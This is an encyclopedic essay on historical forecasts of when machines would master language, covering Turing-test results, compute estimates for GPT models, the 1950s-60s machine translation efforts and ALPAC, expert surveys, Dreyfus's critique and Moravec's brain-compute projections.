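# Historical forecasts of when machines would master language

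## What was being forecast and when it arrived

Since 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by their conversation, people have predicted when computers would reach language-level capability. This is roughly the ability of an ordinary literate person to converse, read, translate and write general text. The programs that reached it are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and write by making such predictions over and over.

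Forecasters meant different things by mastering language, so their forecasts can't all be checked against the same date. Some meant that a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Others meant that it could do a stated job, such as translating an article or writing an essay, and a few meant that it could predict text as well as people can. Language models met these standards in different years, with about six years between the earliest and the latest.

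### Three yardsticks

Turing based his conversation test on a guessing game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, both out of sight. The man tries to pass as the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator identify her. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. Researchers now mostly run a simpler version, the three-party test, in which a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance. In the easier two-party test, the interrogator talks to a single partner and decides whether it is a person.

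Turing predicted that around the year 2000, the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of guessing right after five minutes. Many people quote this as the test's pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on Turing-style tests, points out that it was a separate prediction and never the criterion.

Forecasts about a single named task, such as translation, are easier to judge because the forecaster can say in advance who will decide whether the machine's work is good enough. But they are narrow, since a program that can only translate could fulfil a forecast about translation. The standard also depends heavily on whether the machine has to match a competent amateur or a professional.

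Text prediction is the least familiar measure of language ability and the most exact. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested 60 people on the task that language models are trained to do. Each person worked through a random passage from the web, guessing each token (a word or a fragment of one) before seeing it. They got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same material, and a model less than a thousandth of its size beat every participant. Practice made little difference, as seven people who continued for about five hours stayed near the average. Some of the gap arises because the software splits text into odd fragments, and the gap shrinks considerably when only whole words count.

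Models learn to assign a probability to every possible token, however, not just to guess the most likely one. The usual measure of this is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the predictor is choosing between. Nobody can state 50,000 probabilities, so the researchers showed people pairs of candidate tokens, asked how likely each was, and estimated human perplexity from the answers. The method is noisy, but people again did worse than GPT-2-large, a model from 2019. An older estimate put people well ahead of GPT-3, with a perplexity of 12 against 20.5, but it came from extrapolating a curve far beyond its data.

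### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

Four OpenAI systems show how machines' command of language progressed. GPT-2 (2019) wrote fluent passages and could manage some common tasks, such as summarising. GPT-3 (May 2020) was 117 times larger, and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, described it as different in kind because it could follow directions and pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. This worked at least some of the time for translation, arithmetic, anagrams and the analogy questions from American college entrance tests. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) notes that smaller models had needed retraining for every new task.

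ChatGPT (November 2022) was a model of this family with a chat interface, tuned to do what users asked. A month later, *The Turing Deception* (2022) showed it writing poems about Turing's game in many forms, including a haiku, a limerick, a sonnet and a ballad, though the epic, the elegy, the quatrain and the epigram all used the same line, "In Turing's game of wit and skill". GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and OpenAI reported that it passed a simulated bar exam. It was also the first of the four to do reasonably well in a short conversation test.

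Much of the later argument about dates concerns how much computation such systems needed. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). BlueGene/L, the world's fastest computer in 2005, reached 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s that November. OpenAI did not publish a figure for GPT-2. The blogger dynomight compared four estimates, ranging from 1.9 × 10^20 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and settled on about 10^21, so the figure is reliable only to within a factor of ten.

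GPT-3's figure is more certain because *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, shows the calculation. GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and trained on 300 billion tokens. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 2 to produce a prediction and 4 to work out how the parameter should change. Six times 175 billion times 300 billion gives about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 300 times GPT-2's figure.

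That total is the compute for training, which happens once. For each token it reads or writes, the finished model needs only the 2 FLOP per parameter, or about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP. GPT-3 would have to process 900 billion tokens before its running compute matched its training compute. A forecaster who confuses training compute with the compute for one token is therefore wrong by twelve orders of magnitude.

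Price-performance is how much computation a dollar buys. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, described a recipe for retraining the smallest GPT-2 on 10 billion tokens. By the six-FLOP rule, that is about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP for $20, or 3.7 × 10^17 per dollar. BlueGene/L, which cost $290 million, would have delivered around 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP per dollar if it had run continuously for five years at its November 2005 speed, roughly 1/2,000 as much. The comparison is rough, since one machine is bought and the other rented, and modern AI chips save effort by using less precise arithmetic, but computation clearly became cheaper. *The longest training run* observes that training runs grew faster than price-performance because companies also kept raising their budgets.

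Algorithmic progress also matters. It means reaching the same performance with less training compute, or better performance with the same amount. For example, Google DeepMind's models Gopher and Chinchilla used nearly equal training compute, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists as 5.46 × 10^23 and 5.63 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters, was trained on about four times as much text, and performed better. Forecasters often combine such gains with training compute into a single quantity, effective compute. If methods invented since 2020 let a developer match an older model with a third of the FLOP, a new run of 10^24 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms.

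### Passing as human

Machines first did well on the easier conversation tests. *Who are you?* describes an online game with more than 1.5 million players and two-minute chats, in which people facing a bot identified it only 60% of the time. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) found ambiguous results. GPT-4's performance varied widely with the instructions it was given, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, outscored several versions of it. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), a better-prompted GPT-4 passed for human in 54% of two-party conversations.

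A two-party result shows that people can mistake a machine for a person, but not that they would still do so with a real person alongside for comparison. The best evidence on that comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), an experiment whose first results the researchers circulated in March 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online workers. Each played eight rounds, half as interrogator and half as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then named the one they thought was human. Some models received only a minimal prompt with background information, while others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA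 to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine.

How often interrogators picked the machine as the human, over 1,023 games:

| System | Prompt | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | none | 18% | 27% | 23% |
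| GPT-4o | minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine passed if its score was not significantly below 50%. In both groups, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the actual human significantly more than half the time. LLaMa, an open model from Meta, narrowly passed among the students.

The models' dependence on the persona complicates the result. Jones and Bergen reply that any such system needs instructions, since without them it would admit to being an AI, but they concede that the models could not work out for themselves what would look human. The conversations were also undemanding, so the experiment is good evidence about casual chat but much weaker evidence about reading or thinking. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for derailing chatbots.

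Because five minutes is short, the pair ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that fooling ordinary people is not the same as fooling trained judges. Interrogators who said they knew a lot about language models did no better than the rest. This weakens his objection but does not refute it, because nobody in these experiments had been trained or paid to catch a machine.

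*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge. The team followed Turing's instructions as literally as they could, with separate rooms, no time limit, and a man-imitates-woman game for comparison. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. The paper suggests that short time limits may explain other teams' positive results, but in its own analysis the length of a game did not significantly affect accuracy. The model and prompt look like a better explanation. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and the prompt told it to answer in formal language, close to the opposite of the persona that worked in San Diego.

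The comparison game is the more lasting contribution. Interrogators told the man from the woman in only 16 of 37 games (43%), which is the rate a machine would have to match under Turing's original criterion. Interrogators were right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with its persona. The players and rules differed, so this is only suggestive, but it hardly supports the view that the newer models would have failed a stricter reading of Turing's test.

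A later test in Finnish had a similar result. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to identify ChatGPT 5.2 because training data contains little Finnish and the spoken language differs so much from the written one. They also had the model write its own persona prompt. In 36 games in May 2026, the judges were right 47% of the time, wrong 44% and undecided in the rest. Judges who relied on colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human were wrong more often than right. The sample is too small to rule out a modest real advantage for the judges.

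In late 2026, a well-prompted model can pass for a person in ordinary typed conversation. Passing is harder in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken dialogue, human judges were right 73% of the time. Software can also often detect machine-written chat. The best AI judges in *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) picked the all-human transcript out of a pair about 78% of the time. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) concluded from 72,191 tests on conversation, captioning and other tasks that the gap between machines and people is narrowing. Philosophers still dispute whether any of this amounts to passing "the" Turing test, and Rapaport (2026) tries to untangle that dispute in *Has AI Succeeded?*.

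### Putting dates on the yardsticks

Most forecasts give a single year, usually a median. For one person, this is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened, and for a group it is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by year. If five people say 2020, 2025, 2030, 2050 and 2100, the median is 2030, but the average is 2045 because the 2100 answer raises it. A forecaster whose median is 2030 sees a 50% chance of arrival by that year, so an arrival in 2023 does not by itself refute the forecast. How badly the forecaster did depends on how likely they thought arrival by 2023 was.

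The arrival dates below are those of a system's release, since a model may have an ability for years before anyone measures it.

| Yardstick | System | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts text better than people | GPT-2 | 2019 |
| Does many named tasks on request, unevenly | GPT-3 | May 2020 |
| Does them about as well as an ordinary literate person | ChatGPT, then GPT-4 | November 2022 to March 2023 |
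| Passes a two-party conversation test | GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| Passes a three-party conversation test | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 |

Two of these dates involve judgement. No single experiment shows when models reached an ordinary literate standard in all areas, and a strict reader could put that date later. The three-party date would be seven months earlier if LLaMa-3.1, released in July 2024, is counted as passing with its 45% among the students. For forecasts of general language ability that named no test, March 2023 is the fairest single date.

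A forecast with a median of 2023 would have been four years too late for text prediction, right for literate-level tasks and the two-party test, and two years too early for the three-party test. The error in Turing's prediction for about 2000 also depends on the test. Some versions of GPT-4 met his 70% figure in 2023, but no machine passed the three-party test until 2025.

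## Forecasts from expert judgement, 1950 to 1990

Turing published the arithmetic behind his forecast for about the year 2000. Over the next forty years, most experts who predicted when machines would master language gave no calculations. They looked at recent progress, judged how much remained and named a number of years. Governments spent large sums based on some of these judgements.

### Turing's arithmetic

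In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing estimated how much storage a machine would need to play his imitation game. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity then ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. He favoured the low end, supposed that higher thought used only a small part of the brain's capacity, and said he would be surprised if the game required more than 10^9 bits, about 125 megabytes. Engineers could already build machines with 10^7 bits of storage. He thought machines were already fast enough, since electronic parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

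The remaining task was to write the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years would write 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 digits, or about 1.1 × 10^9, enough to fill the machine's storage if they discarded nothing. This is a small model of research effort that divides the amount of work by the rate at which people work, giving 3,000 person-years. But Turing started from the fifty years and solved for the number of people, so the calculation shows that his date was feasible, not that it was the most likely one.

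Turing's storage figure was a good forecast of hardware, as ordinary personal computers had about 10^9 bits of memory around 2000, but a poor estimate of what the task needs. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which narrowly passed the three-party test among students, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they fill 6.5 × 10^12 bits, 6,500 times his figure, although nobody knows how small a model could be and still pass. He was more wrong about speed. A computer of 1950 did roughly a thousand operations a second, so it would have taken about eleven years to do the 3.5 × 10^11 operations GPT-3 needs for a single token.

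Turing's estimate was for programming by hand, but language models get their parameters from training. He half expected this, remarking that a faster method than sixty programmers seemed desirable and proposing to build a simple "child" machine and teach it. He did not estimate how much teaching or computation that would take, and those turned out to be the quantities that mattered. In a 1952 BBC discussion, the mathematician Max Newman asked him about a harder test, with no questions barred, and Turing replied that it was at least a hundred years away.

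### Machine translation, 1954 to 1966

Translation was the first language task to attract both substantial funding and a forecast of success within a few years. On 7 January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. The program used a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, the linguist who led the Georgetown team, said that machines might be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

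The team had picked sentences that suited the program. The demonstration therefore gave no evidence of how the program would perform with a full dictionary, where most common words have several meanings and each such word multiplies the possible readings of a sentence.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom MIT had hired in 1951 as the field's first full-time researcher, had concluded by 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable. His best-known example was a child who finds his toy box in a pen. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a small enclosure, and a reader chooses the enclosure because toy boxes are bigger than writing pens. Grammar and the neighbouring words don't determine the meaning, so a machine would also need information about the usual sizes of things. Other sentences could depend on quite different facts, so it would eventually need an encyclopaedia of everything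 people know, which Bar-Hillel thought it was hopeless to try to supply. He was right that translation needs general knowledge but wrong that nobody could get it into a machine, since language models learn enough of it from text to resolve sentences like his.

American research depended on the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency, which spent about $20 million on machine translation in roughly a decade. In October 1963 they asked for outside advice, which led to the creation of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The National Academy of Sciences published the committee's report, *Language and Machines*, in 1966.

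Pierce's committee treated translation as a service that the government bought, and asked whether machines could supply it more cheaply. It found that human translators were cheap and plentiful. The federal government employed 262 translators and clerk-translators in the United States in October 1962, and the translators among them earned about $6,850 a year on average, against a median of $9,000 for government scientists. Around 500 more were looking for work through the employment service in Washington, which had no requests for full-time translators. Demand was also smaller than the volume of foreign research suggested. In one sample of physics abstracts, 76% of the papers were in English, and studies indicated that a scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less.

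Machine output needed a human editor. The committee judged machine translation slower and less accurate than human translation and about twice as expensive. It saw no immediate or predictable prospect of a useful system, but it gave no date and did not declare the task impossible. Its findings mostly concerned costs in the 1960s.

The committee did want the government to keep paying for basic research on language. A senior science panel worried that readers would miss this, so Pierce added a statement proposing $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, spread over four or five centres. He argued that small experiments and miniature models of language had been seriously misleading, and that the real problems appeared only when grammars, dictionaries and text collections passed a certain size. This is a fair criticism of the 1954 demonstration, and later experience with language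 models supported his point about scale.

Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI predictions for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes a standard textbook as saying that the government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. That slightly overstates the cuts, since the Air Force kept using machine translation and installed a new system, Systran, in 1970. But American research shrank to very little for more than a decade. Dostert's forecast was about sixty years too early if the standard is an ordinary literate person's translation of general text.

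### Polling the experts

Two years before Pierce's committee reported, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, asked a much wider group about translation. It used the Delphi method, which collects experts' judgements by post so that nobody defers to a famous colleague or a persuasive talker. For their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people, and 82 took part, roughly half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, on subjects such as scientific breakthroughs, automation and space, each answered four questionnaires about two months apart.

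The science panel first listed developments it thought were needed and feasible within fifty years. In the second round, each member spread probabilities for each development over a series of time periods, and the researchers calculated the year by which that member gave it a 50% chance of happening. They then took the median of those years and the quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarter of the answers. In the last two rounds, they told members the majority view, asked dissenters for their reasons, shared those reasons and invited everyone to reconsider.

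The science panel's median forecast for automated language translators was 1972, only eight years ahead. The automation panel forecast that a translator with correct grammar would arrive between 1974 and 1979. The panels were also confident in their forecasts. Among those that gave both figures, the date for 90% confidence was typically 1.8 times as far away as the date for 50%. At that ratio, the science panel would have been 90% confident of having translators by about 1978.

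It is hard to say how wrong this forecast was. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), a short RAND retrospective, counts automated translators among the predictions that came true but does not address when they did. The Air Force had a program that produced usable rough translations by the mid-1960s, which would satisfy a loose reading of the item. If the item meant a translator as good as a competent person, the panel was some fifty years early. Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous, and that some required a single date for something that would develop gradually.

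The automation panel also forecast when a machine would be able to understand a standard IQ test and score above 150. Its final median was 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000. The forecast bears on language ability because the machine had to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. No machine could take such a test unaided until the 2020s, so the median was more than thirty years early.

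The researchers first asked the panel about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter answered "never". They replaced this question with the one about the IQ test, and the median answer was 1995. After they added a note on what "understand" meant, the median moved to 1990 and the range of answers narrowed sharply. Some of this apparent agreement came from asking an easier and clearer question. Some may have come from a change in who was answering, since only 15% of the automation panel's members completed all four questionnaires and 42% completed just one.

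Eight years later the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. He asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Muehlhauser, who knew of no earlier survey of this kind, reports that 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The median answer fell between 1992 and 2022.

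Language models reached an ordinary literate standard in about March 2023, 51 years after the survey. Judged on language alone, the largest group, which answered "more than fifty years", was right, if only just, and those who chose 20 to 50 years were not necessarily far off. But the survey asked about adult human intelligence, which covers much more than language, so this comparison makes the early dates look more accurate than they were. Michie also didn't ask how confident people were. Even so, the most popular answer shows that the field was not promising quick results.

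### Two bets on language in the 1980s

Most of the excitement about AI in the early 1980s was about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow job such as configuring computer orders. Muehlhauser found little sign that people expected these to lead to human-level AI soon. But two large projects of the period aimed at language, and their targets make them easy to judge.

Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981 as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The planners wanted machines that could reason with logical rules, understand speech and translate between Japanese and other languages. The translator was to have a vocabulary of 100,000 words and do 90% of the work correctly, with people handling the rest. That was a more cautious promise than Dostert's, though the need for a human editor had made the American systems of the 1960s uneconomic.

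The Japanese government had spent about 54 billion yen, over $400 million, by 1992. The engineers built specialised parallel computers that ran logic programs quickly, but cheaper general-purpose machines overtook them, and the project largely dropped its ambitions for translation and speech. Faster reasoning was little help because nobody had written down the knowledge the programs needed to reason with.

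American companies had responded to the Japanese plan by founding a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. There, in 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, an attempt to write down the everyday knowledge that Bar-Hillel had thought nobody could supply. Staff entered facts and rules, such as that people stay dead once they die, in a logical language. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He expected Cyc to know enough by the mid-1990s to learn the rest mainly by reading.

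When Lenat died in 2023, Cyc had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and held some 30 million statements. It had needed about six times the labour and more than a hundred times the entries he had estimated. Cyc found some commercial uses but never began to teach itself from ordinary text, as he had hoped it would. Its labour was two-thirds of Turing's 3,000 person-years, which makes it the closest anyone has come to trying the hand-programming Turing described. It also shows why such estimates run over, since Lenat could measure how fast his staff worked but not how much they would have to write.

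### Were the early forecasters all overconfident?

Muehlhauser went back to the original sources and found only partial support for the common view that AI researchers in this period kept promising human-level machines within a decade or two and kept being wrong. He put the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973 and agreed that several founders of the field were far too optimistic, but found that later writers often exaggerate what those founders said.

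The most extreme quotation is probably false. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Researchers at Stanford said that the reporter had described robot demonstrations that never took place, and the article called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that success might take four to four hundred years, though Muehlhauser found no evidence that either man gave such a range before 1977.

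In 1967 Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, so he was not a cautious forecaster even if the *Life* quotation is left out.

The defence of Herbert Simon, another founder, is weaker. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work that a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their advantage in jobs that need flexible movement, some kinds of problem-solving or face-to-face service. But Simon was talking about comparative advantage, which would leave work for people even if machines were better at everything, because people would specialise in the jobs where they were least far behind. This caveat doesn't limit his forecast of what machines would be able to do, which was wrong.

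I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, stated his uncertainty explicitly. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or from about 1972 to 1989. By 1970 he was predicting a machine that surpassed human intellect in 1994, give or take ten years. His ranges were much too narrow, though he moved his date later as the evidence came in.

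Other experts doubted these forecasts at the time. In a 1961 panel discussion, Pierce, who later chaired the translation committee, heard McCarthy and Minsky speak and told them he was not at all converted. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that translation programs conveyed the general idea of a text but made frequent errors. He thought first-rate translation would require some primitive notion of meaning, which might take considerable time and innovation. Collections of forecasts leave both men out partly because neither gave a date, and researchers who expect no success soon have little reason to publish one.

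This bias affects the best-known statistical study of such predictions. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Over a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and those of predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added little, and that forecasters seemed drawn to dates near enough to be interesting but too far off for anyone to check soon.

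The study provides less evidence about the early decades than people often assume. Muehlhauser sorted a later version of the collection, with 65 individual forecasts, and found that only five came from AI scientists before 1971 and just three were made between 1971 and 1992. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

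The study is good evidence that people chose their dates without much method, but not that they always chose dates too early. The habitual answer, "twenty years", was decades too early when given in 1960 but right about language when given in 2003.

In the period up to 1990, some individual forecasters were overconfident, and so were the Delphi panels, even though their members had every chance to correct one another. The field as a whole was not overconfident, since Michie's respondents were already divided in 1972 and few experts after about 1973 considered human-level AI possible in the medium term.

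### Dreyfus's objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus went further than the other sceptics by arguing that the whole approach would stall. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND in 1965, set out his case, which he expanded in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He observed that work on translation, games, problem-solving and pattern recognition had all brought quick success on simple cases and then little further progress. Researchers assumed that the first success was the start of continuous progress, which Dreyfus compared to climbing a tree and reporting progress towards the moon.

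Dreyfus also offered an explanation for the stall. To understand a sentence, a reader must know which facts matter. A programmer can write a rule that picks out those facts, but the rule applies only in certain situations, so the program needs a second rule to recognise those situations, a third to tell when the second applies, and so on. People avoid this regress because they already have a sense of what is going on when they come to a sentence, and they notice what matters without consulting rules. If he was right, adding more rules would never enable a program to understand language as people do, however fast the computer.

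AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus, and those who replied often misstated his claims. Muehlhauser, who had expected to side with the researchers, judged the 1965 critique largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. Events over the next two decades support his judgement. Cyc in particular was close to a direct test, since its staff kept adding rules for forty years and it never became able to read on its own.

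Dreyfus mistakenly wrote "digital computer" when his argument applied only to computers that follow hand-written rules. Language models run on digital computers, but no programmer tells them which facts are relevant. They learn from examples how context changes the meaning of words, which is much closer to how Dreyfus thought people do it. He also believed that human understanding depends on having a body and human needs, and he later doubted that neural networks lacking these could generalise as people do. Models trained on text alone are strong evidence against that view for language, but not for physical skills.

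Dreyfus showed why one method would fail but could not say when a different one would work. Shannon came closer to describing the alternative. In the 1961 discussion, he suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which the work was spread over many components and none had a simple, easily described job. His description fits a neural network reasonably well. He thought the hardware would probably be ready if someone solved the design problem within a few years.

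Minsky was as optimistic as anyone about hardware. He told the same meeting that the IBM 704, a 1954 computer, might conceivably match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, though he doubted it. The 704 could do about 12,000 floating-point additions a second. At that speed, it would have needed more than two billion years to train GPT-2. The computers in AI laboratories became barely more powerful for decades afterwards.

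## Forecasts that matched computers to the brain

Minsky's guess about the IBM 704 had little basis, because nobody in 1961 had a good estimate of how much computing a mind needs. Some later forecasters estimated how many operations a second the brain performs, projected when a computer at a given price would match it, and expected machines with human abilities at about that time. The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known version of this calculation. His forecast, the 2020s, looks much more accurate than most of the dates that came from expert judgement.

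### From the retina to the whole brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it fairly well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. He measured computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections.
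2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, roughly 100,000 times that of the retina.
4. Matching the whole brain therefore takes 1,000 × 100,000 MIPS, which is 100 million MIPS or 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion instructions a second allows only 1,000 for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He agreed that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, but he was estimating the computing power needed for efficient programs that do the same work as groups of about a thousand neurons.

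Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess performance was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, because nobody had measured that fraction and Moravec could have said much the same of a tenth or a hundredth.

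Other researchers questioned the step from the retina to the brain. *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) collects their comments with Moravec's replies. Anders Sandberg, who worked on computer models of the brain, pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure was too small, but by Sandberg's own ratio it was ten to a hundred times too large. Sandberg also made an estimate from the wiring of the cortex. He counted 10^14 links between small columns of cells, each carrying about 100 signals a second, and allowed one instruction per signal. That gives 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

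Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than the number of neurons, because evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one. He also thought that counting signals measured the brain's activity rather than the useful result. He accepted that the retina might be atypical in either direction. The estimates in this exchange run from 10^6 to 10^10 MIPS, a factor of 10,000. If computers double in speed every year, that difference moves the date by only about thirteen years.

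### Why a cheap computer

The largest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS. Moravec expected their successors to pass his figure for the brain within a decade, but he expected humanlike machines later because of the cost. He doubted that anyone would dedicate a $20 million computer to making one artificial person when millions of real people were available for much less. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, which he took to mean about $1,000 for the computer.

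Moravec's date for a $1,000 computer that matched the brain depended on how fast prices fell. By his account, computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS, so matching the brain at that price would take about 26.6 more doublings. That point would come in about 2017 with yearly doublings, or about 2030 with doublings every 18 months. Moravec predicted the 2020s and expected home computers to have the hardware before 2030.

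In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need 10^13 operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. By 1998 he had raised the requirement tenfold, but the price of computing was also falling faster, so his dates barely changed.

These dates were for hardware, and Moravec was less consistent about when machines would have human abilities. In one of his replies he wrote of working patiently towards AI "around 2020". In the essay, he compared human skills to a landscape that was slowly flooding. Arithmetic was already under water, chess was in the foothills, and social interaction, movement and hand-eye coordination were on the highest peaks. He expected the water to cover those peaks within half a century, or by about 2048. He never gave language its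 own date, and people who credit him with predicting language models are applying his hardware date to an ability he put among the last to arrive.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec also had to explain why AI had progressed so little while computers improved so fast. He argued that AI researchers had not been getting the faster computers. General computing power grew about a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at around 1 MIPS.

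Computers used for AI stayed at about 1 MIPS or less from the 1960s through the 1980s because, as prices fell, AI groups bought cheaper machines, and more of them, instead of faster ones. In the 1950s, the few AI centres had used the largest computers of the day. During the 1960s they used medium-sized machines that cost a few million dollars and provided a good fraction of 1 MIPS. Military support fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and for most of the 1970s researchers made do with ageing PDP-10 computers that ran at just under 1 MIPS. Funding improved in the early 1980s, but more groups now shared it, and many bought a $100,000 Vax that ran at 1 MIPS. A few years later individual researchers had their own $10,000 workstations, which were about as fast. Once 1 MIPS cost $1,000, there was no reason to buy anything cheaper, and the power of AI computers rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and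 500 MIPS by 1998.

Moravec somewhat exaggerated how little the computing power available to AI programs had grown. The IBM 704 performed 12,000 floating-point additions a second, well short of "a good fraction of a MIPS". Even so, AI programs clearly did not get most of the hundred-thousandfold gain.

Chess was his main example of what AI could do without this limit. Computer makers liked the publicity and lent chess programmers their best machines, and the programs improved from dreadful play in the 1950s to beating the world champion. But chess programs benefit unusually directly from speed, because a faster machine can look further ahead with the same program. In the commentary, the physicist Włodzisław Duch noted that Japan's Fifth Generation project had also stressed speed and achieved little, and that a machine needs the right structure as well.

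Moravec had better evidence from speech and reading. Programs became good at recognising printed text in the late 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS. Programmers designed the rules for detecting letters by hand. Above 100 MIPS, programs began to learn unfamiliar typefaces from examples. In 1992 a Carnegie Mellon group demonstrated Sphinx II, which could recognise several thousand spoken words from almost any English speaker. It had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by volunteers. Moravec concluded that as computers became faster, programs would learn more and programmers would specify less, which is a good description of how language models developed.

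But the freeze does not explain why language models took so long. By Moravec's figures, the supercomputers of 1990 did about a billion calculations a second. Training GPT-2, which required about 10^21 FLOP, would have taken one of them more than 30,000 years. Better-equipped AI groups might have discovered useful methods sooner, but they could not have trained a model like GPT-2 on any budget.

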